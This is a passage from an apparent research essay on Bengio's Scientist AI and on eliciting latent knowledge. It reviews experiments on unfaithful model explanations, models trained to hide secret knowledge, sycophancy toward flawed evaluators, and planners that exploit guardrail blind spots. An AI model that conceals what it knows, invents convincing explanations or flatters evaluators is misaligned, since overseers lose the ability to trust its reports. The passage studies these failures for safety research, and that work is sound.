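The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns training strategies that may output any agent that performs perfectly in training. Scientist AI's objective is meant to leave no such choice. Bengio and colleagues require a loss J with

J(Q) = 0 if Q gives the posterior probability for every query, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise.

Some of the queries are about latent statements, so two predictors that agree about every record but disagree about the lake could not both have zero loss. If developers had such an objective and training reached its minimum, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

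But nobody labels the latent statements, so something else has to determine their probabilities. In the lake example, suppose we swap the meanings of "polluted" and "not polluted". The state now called "polluted" has a prior probability of 80%, and in that state the laboratory reports pollution 10% of the time and the newspaper 30%. After both sources report pollution, the probability of "polluted" is now 20% instead of 80%. The model still needs five numbers, and every combination of reports is exactly as likely as before, so more reports from these two sources would not show which meaning is right.

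The swap looks absurd because people assume that sources report pollution more often when it is there. A prior that includes this assumption makes the posterior unique and gives the right answer, but a prior that favored the swapped version would also make it unique, and training would then lead the predictor to the wrong answer. A unique optimum therefore guarantees only that training has a definite target. That target is honest in the ordinary sense only if the prior and the data give the words their intended meaning, which semantic anchoring is supposed to achieve.

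Friedl and colleagues do not examine this possibility, because they assume that the developers and the system share a language. They acknowledge that without this assumption, even defining an honest answer may be hard. Their theorem is therefore a poor guide to Scientist AI in both directions. The design can avoid the condition of indifference and still learn the wrong meaning.

Switching from assertions to probabilities does not solve the problem either. Friedl and colleagues study systems that state a single value, such as "the sun is shining", whereas Scientist AI gives probabilities. There are well-known scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by stating the probabilities it holds. But these rules can only be applied once the outcome is known, so they can score a forecast of the water test but not a probability for something nobody will ever observe.

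Training also stops before it reaches the minimum. Suppose that on one training query in a million, a predictor simulates people's wrong answer, and each such answer adds 5 bits to its loss. Its average loss is then only 0.000005 bits above the minimum, which the ordinary errors of a large network could easily hide. Bengio and colleagues require that safety-relevant queries get a minimum share of the training weight, which would make such errors count for more. Developers would still need a way to compute the loss on those queries without knowing the correct posterior.

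Similar ties arise among claims about causes, which make up most of a theory. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person's mass in kilograms and in pounds. A model in which the kilogram figure determines the pound figure fits the data as well as the reverse. That choice is unimportant, but in other cases the direction of cause matters a great deal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier proposal, argues that a system cannot find the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions of its own. It concludes that a system trained only on associations in fixed data will fall short, however much data it gets.

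The 2026 design makes causal assumptions, for example that causes don't come after their effects. Its data can include experiments people have already run, so the system doesn't have to perform every experiment itself. A commenter on the critique suggested also assuming that people are usually right when they describe causes. This is probably a sensible prior and would settle many ties, but it would settle them in favor of the theory that people accept. The critic replied that such a system would only index human knowledge.

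### Withholding without lying

Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and does not claim to have one. In the 2025 talk, Bengio described a predictor that is trained on statements whose truth is certain and then classifies new statements as true, false or unknown. It may use deductions that go beyond human ability. At worst, it may learn to answer "true" or "false" only where people could have worked out the answer, and "unknown" everywhere else. Its answers would then leave out some of its latent knowledge, but the confident ones would still be correct. Someone deciding whether to allow a risky action could treat "unknown" as a no.

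Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio rewords them as statements about probability. "The plan will cause harm" becomes "the posterior probability that the plan will cause harm is between 90% and 95%". The prior and the data determine whether this statement is true, although working that out may take an enormous amount of computation. In the finished design, a guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would increase the risk of harm, compared with withholding it. LawZero gives the example of someone who asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

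Uncertainty about meaning can also make the system more cautious. Suppose the predictor gives the factual reading of "someone will steal the diamond" a weight of 10% and the reading "people will believe that someone stole it" a weight of 90%. If the probability is 99% on the factual reading and 1% on the other, the weighted average is 10.8%. That may well be enough to reject the plan, even though most of the weight is on the wrong reading. This is an advantage over a reporter that commits to one interpretation, but it depends on the factual reading keeping some weight, which Bengio and colleagues assume and do not prove.

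The argument that the system will not lie is most convincing for mathematics. A proof checker may fail to find a proof, but it almost never accepts an invalid one, so a predictor that imitates it will err by saying "unknown". People looking at camera footage can instead see a diamond and confidently say it is safe when it is not. A predictor that learned to answer wherever people think they can tell would make the same mistake. Contextualization would keep most such human judgments out of the factual records, but the predictor would then have to extend what it learned from theorems and measurements to very different questions.

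Rare errors can also matter more than their frequency suggests. Bengio and colleagues' result on overconfidence concerns typical queries and leaves adversarial ones out of scope, but a system that plans by searching doesn't produce typical queries. If, for one plan in a million, the predictor is wrongly confident that the plan is safe, a search through ten million plans will meet about ten such plans, and may pick one of them if it selects for the lowest estimated risk. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that a fully adversarial contest with an imperfect guardrail is hopeless. His remedy is to train the planner and the guardrail together, so that the planner does not optimize hard where the guardrail is uncertain.

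Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge the predictor can't put into words may stay hidden, and they point out that this doesn't count as overconfidence under their definition. They worry more about a network that pursues a goal of its own while producing coherent explanations. They argue that either the goal would show up in the explanations or the network would have to make many coordinated errors to hide it. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm occurs only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

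Their safety theorem does not assume independence. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar losses, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. The proof is a few lines of algebra once C exists. That both numbers are small enough to be useful is a claim they support with informal arguments, mainly that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

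The human simulator is a difficult case for those arguments because it doesn't need thousands of separate accidents. One rule, "report what people would conclude", produces all the errors, and they all occur where people overlook a danger. If specifying the rule took 1,000 bits, the corresponding odds would be about one in 10³⁰¹, which is tiny but vastly greater than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Training could then raise those odds enormously, since the predictor has to learn a great deal about people to explain what they write. None of this requires a hidden goal or a reward for causing harm. The errors become dangerous when someone uses the predictor to choose among plans and one of the plans exploits what people overlook.

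Bengio and colleagues count predictors with a systematic shift in meaning among the dangerous ones, which they expect to be rare. They propose testing this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not establish it.

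## What experiments show about written explanations and hidden knowledge

Experiments on language models have begun to partly answer how often training produces a human simulator. Some researchers compare a model's explanation with the computation behind its answer. Others give a model knowledge that it won't state and try to recover it with a separate reporter. Most of the models tested are small or out of date, so how their reports fail matters more than the exact scores.

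### Explanations learned from people

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum at about 92. Another part worked out the last digit, using a learned rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

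When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how it computed the answer in that conversation and found the same two parts. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating human-written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. If so, the explanation came from something very like a human simulator.

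The explanation correctly describes how to add, but not how Claude got the answer, so this is the failure in which a rationale plays no part in the prediction. A reader who used the explanation to predict the model's mistakes might expect an answer to be off by ten only when there is a digit to carry. Claude's real method could make that mistake on 32 + 54, where nothing carries. If it estimated the sum at about 80, the closest number ending in 6 would be 76 instead of the correct answer, 86.

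Claude's explanations are sometimes accurate. When it found the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its computation, which included finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted answer. Anthropic warns that such invented steps can be very convincing.

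Failing to find a calculation is fairly weak evidence that the model didn't perform it, because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. Interventions give stronger evidence. For example, Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". An explanation that mentions Texas would therefore be faithful on that point.

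Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that winds around as it moves forward. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as people add hours on a clock. This could produce the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15, for example, because moving forward nine positions from 6 on a ten-position dial leads to 5. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations of numbers, for example to work out which month comes six months after August.

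A direct translator could explain these methods in a paragraph. Few people would have guessed them, but people can follow them once someone has found them. An honest explanation can therefore be short even when the model's method is strange.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A theory reporter is supposed to describe the world, so it needs a predictor that has learned something worth describing. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined this with planetary orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999.

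According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force, then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its answers. They did this for five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

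Symbolic regression is a crude way to report a network's theory, and it cannot simulate people because it contains no model of them. Here it produced no sensible theory. The search allowed only short formulas built from a few operations, so its results may be poor summaries of something longer. But a second test also found no sign of a sensible theory. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 100 small tasks in which the right answer depended only on a planet's true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. The researchers conclude that it behaves as if it has learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

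Networks that predict moves in the board game Othello show what such a predictor might learn instead. Their top predictions are almost always legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained some of these networks further to output the whole board. Even when a network's board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true board. To predict legal moves, a network needs to distinguish two positions only if they allow different moves. Similarly, a predictor that has seen only undisturbed blocks and tubs in the Game of Life doesn't need a variable that separates them, because both give a steady total of 4. If it hasn't learned one, the reporter has no latent knowledge of the difference to pass on.

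Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models that were advanced at the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the path of a planet and the force at ten of 450 points, then asked it to estimate the rest. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had surely read Newton's law many times, and if asked for a theory of the orbits, they would probably have stated it. That theory would have been a poor guide to their own estimates, even though the physics was good.

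The main test measures what a network easily learns next, which may differ from what it represents while forecasting. The test also requires researchers to name the theory they are looking for, so they could miss one that nobody thought to test.

### A predictor with a different theory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found such a theory. They traced part of the earlier failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also simplified the world to a single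 planet moving around a fixed sun.

They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough to use Newton's law. For a short time step Δt,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³,

where each position is an arrow from the sun to the planet, r is the length of the current arrow, and M is the sun's mass. The last term is the pull of gravity. With a long history, a network can do what Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century, which is to fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. Linear probes for the two theories gave these results:

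| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with the long history also made better long-range forecasts, since a fitted curve is less sensitive to noise. So the better predictor had a compact theory, Kepler's. A direct translator attached to that network should write about ellipses, while a human simulator writing for physicists would give Newton's law. Both texts would be true, and the physicists would probably prefer the second.

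The difference would matter if something struck the planet. The network that uses forces needs only two positions from after the collision. At that point, the network that fits ellipses would still have 98 positions from the old orbit in its input. Liu and colleagues speculate that models that have learned the mechanism will handle unfamiliar cases better.

The scores of about 0.9 need careful reading because, in this simplified world, any two successive positions determine both the force and the ellipse, so a probe may partly recover either one from a network that doesn't use it. Vafa and colleagues similarly argue that probes in general cannot show which of several readable quantities a network relies on. In Othello, for example, earlier probes gave different results depending on whether they described the board by color or by whose turn it was.

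These studies complicate the goal of an honest theory reporter. If a predictor uses a patchwork of rules, an honest report on it would be a long list of those rules and the cases each covers. A textbook would be more useful for understanding gravity, but someone who wants to know how far to trust the predictor's forecasts needs the list. Developers can't tell from accuracy alone whether their predictor has a neat theory or a patchwork, and a reporter that always writes the neat theory would hide the difference.

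### Reporters that read activations

Other experiments begin with models that have knowledge they do not state. In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), linear probes could recover correct answers from the models' activations even when the models' outputs were wrong, according to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026). Such a probe answers only the question it was built for, so researchers have since trained reporters that can take any question in ordinary language.

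Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made such a reporter from a language model. An activation oracle receives a question together with activations from another model, the target, and answers in words. The oracle starts as a copy of the target's base model. To insert an activation v, Karvonen and colleagues add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the question, after scaling it to the same length:

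h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the target had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a movie review was positive, or had to give up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before or after the activations. The researchers always knew the right answer because it was in the text or followed from it.

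As with the two reporters in the SmartVault, two kinds of oracle can give the right answers in training. One reads what the target has inferred. The other reconstructs the text from the activations and answers as any reader of that text could. Researchers call this second strategy text inversion, and it corresponds to H(v(z)), with a text in place of the video. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions about something that the target knows but the text does not reveal.

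In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One family hints at a secret word without saying it, another adapts its replies to the user's gender, and a third follows coded instructions that it won't reveal. Karvonen and colleagues report that, on these models, their oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. It identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

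The secret word was not in the text, so text inversion alone could not have found it. When the oracle was right, it was acting at least partly as a direct translator. Many of its wrong answers were probably guesses, so its errors do not show that it was acting as a human simulator the rest of the time. Karvonen and colleagues had not trained it to express uncertainty, and it often answered with little basis.

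They also trained targets on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle had to report facts such as the person's favorite food. Oracles for the three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, up from about 5% before oracle training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The targets themselves answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly. Asking also worked well for the secrets, where the most effective technique Cywiński and colleagues found was to write the beginning of a sentence and let the model finish it. The concealed knowledge in these models was therefore easy to elicit as ordinary text, which may not be true of what a predictor has learned about a vault.

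One test comes closer to a written theory. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice on narrow subjects, such as risky investments, and subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's. The oracle described the difference, and an AI agent used the description to write a hypothesis about what the training had changed. The hypotheses averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the training. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. The hypotheses were roughly correct but left out the part a safety researcher would care about most. But most of the models behaved normally outside the narrow subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

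### Making text inversion fail

Oracles did less well on more realistic problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes tests of publicly released oracles for Qwen3. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and they made up details when the researchers pressed them to be specific. Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it could sometimes answer from its own knowledge, and even a correct answer of this kind would be unrelated to the target's state.

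Some of the low scores came from how the researchers measured success. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the oracle had to detect whether the target was flattering the user. The oracle nearly always answered "no" and was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But given one case with flattery and one without, it would have leaned more toward "yes" on the case with flattery 83% of the time.

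Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions to make text inversion less effective. They had another language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the target's activations might already contain the answer. The oracle saw only the activations from the first part. On their benchmark, which corrects for guessing, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. With activations from several layers and other changes, the score reached 0.435.

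This method breaks the tie without requiring a person to know what the target is thinking, because the answer comes from the target's own later text. It works only if the hidden knowledge eventually appears in that text, and knowledge that a camera feed is permanently faked might never appear.

Another comparison addresses the human simulator more directly. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. They gave the oracle the activations and gave an ordinary copy of the model the full text. Before their improvements, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation. With activations from the last 50 tokens it scored 2.10, which was higher than the copy's score. This is some evidence that the oracle used information a reader could not see, although 2.10 is still a low score.

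Even the improved oracles frequently make things up. Bauer and colleagues found that repeating a question helps. In a version of the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 19.4% remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of those. This removes unstable guesses but would not expose a systematic error, because a reporter that always gives the conclusion a reader would draw will give the same answer every time.

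### Feedback from evaluators with known faults

The oracles learned mostly from correct answers, whereas Harris and colleagues used flawed feedback and described its flaws to the model. This reduced false agreement in their arithmetic experiment, where the model checked users' sums, and the reward helps to explain why. Telling a user that a wrong answer was wrong earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Honesty therefore earned more than agreement with about half of the evaluators in training.

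A model given each evaluator's suggestibility could learn that honesty earns more when suggestibility is low, then extend that pattern to an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero. For a model without that information, agreeing with a wrong answer and correcting it both earned 1 point on average, so the reward favored neither. The experiment shows that models can extend a trend beyond the evaluators they were trained with. In the SmartVault there may be no such trend, because every evaluator fails to detect the same flawless fake.

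Their other experiment was harder in this respect, because no training example showed the desired behavior. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers to political questions written from four partisan perspectives, with the perspective named in each prompt. At test time, the prompt named an unbiased evaluator, which no training prompt had named. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the pairs of answers as even-handed. The figure was 49.8% when the training prompts didn't name a perspective, and 49.4% when they named one that didn't match the answer, so the benefit did not come just from adding words to the prompt.

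A model with no such training, given the same instruction to be unbiased, scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. That was 32 points higher than the model trained without the labels, and adding the labels closed less than half of this gap. Harris and colleagues treat the results as directional, partly because the judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

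In both experiments, the trained model may still have been simulating a better evaluator. That would be enough to reveal the hidden fact if the model took the prompt to describe someone who knew it. But Harris and colleagues raise the possibility that a model will take the description to mean the kind of evaluator that really exists. A prompt describing a perfect judge of the vault might then produce the answers of a good human inspector.

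Repeating the same training with different random seeds can also measure how often the wrong behavior appears in a particular setting, which the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not determine. Harris and colleagues did this in the arithmetic experiment, but their nine runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Indirect evidence on penalties and wording

None of these experiments compared reporters with and without a penalty on complexity or computation time. Harris and colleagues review less direct evidence on complexity. Neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, even without a penalty. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels also correct some of its errors, and they do better if they first practice the task without labels. These findings fit the idea that honest answers can be the simplest ones when the model already has a prominent concept for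 the truth. But Harris and colleagues also list flattery as a simple habit that fits flawed feedback well, so a preference for simplicity could favor either the honest reporter or the human simulator.

Limiting the planetary networks to two past positions changed which theory they learned, so a restriction can select one of two theories that both predict well. However, this restriction applied to the predictor, not to a reporter, and it made long-range forecasts worse. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. A scientist studying an unknown process could also try short histories, since many physical laws need only a short history, but would have less reason to trust the result.

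These studies also did not test Scientist AI's distinction between factual statements and communication acts. The experiment on political questions has a similar structure, because every training answer came with a named perspective and the test required an answer without one. The 15-point gain is mildly encouraging, but an answer can be even-handed without being true, so the experiment is weak evidence that a model would learn to use "X is true" with the intended meaning.

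The Dallas experiment suggests a more direct test for written scientific theories. Researchers could change one mechanism in the predictor's state and check whether its forecast and the reporter's text change together. Comparing a theory with the real system, as Ji and colleagues did for theories written by AI agents, can establish that the theory is right, but not that the predictor relied on it.

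### Secrets that the experimenters chose

Like the researchers who probed models for hidden random processes, these experimenters knew the right answers in advance, and they used this knowledge to improve their methods. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Bauer and colleagues chose which layers to read after finding where their benchmark score was highest. A developer who does not know the hidden fact cannot tune a reporter this way and would have to assume that settings that worked on known secrets also work on unknown ones.

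The hidden facts were also easy to put into words. "Tree" and "pizza" were in the oracle's vocabulary, and the oracle shared most of its training with the model it was reading. The oracle experiments therefore tested whether a reporter can find familiar concepts, not concepts that have no human name. This makes their failures more informative than their successes, because an oracle that often cannot find a person's favorite food is unlikely to do better with an unknown principle of physics, and even an oracle that always found the food might fail to find the principle.

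Researchers could get closer to the real problem by using an invented world like the one seen only through cell counts. They would know about the cells, but the people who trained and judged the reporter would not. The Game of Life would be a poor choice, because language models have read about it and could describe the cells without learning anything from the predictor. An unpublished world with different rules would avoid this, although a person would still have thought of its hidden concepts.
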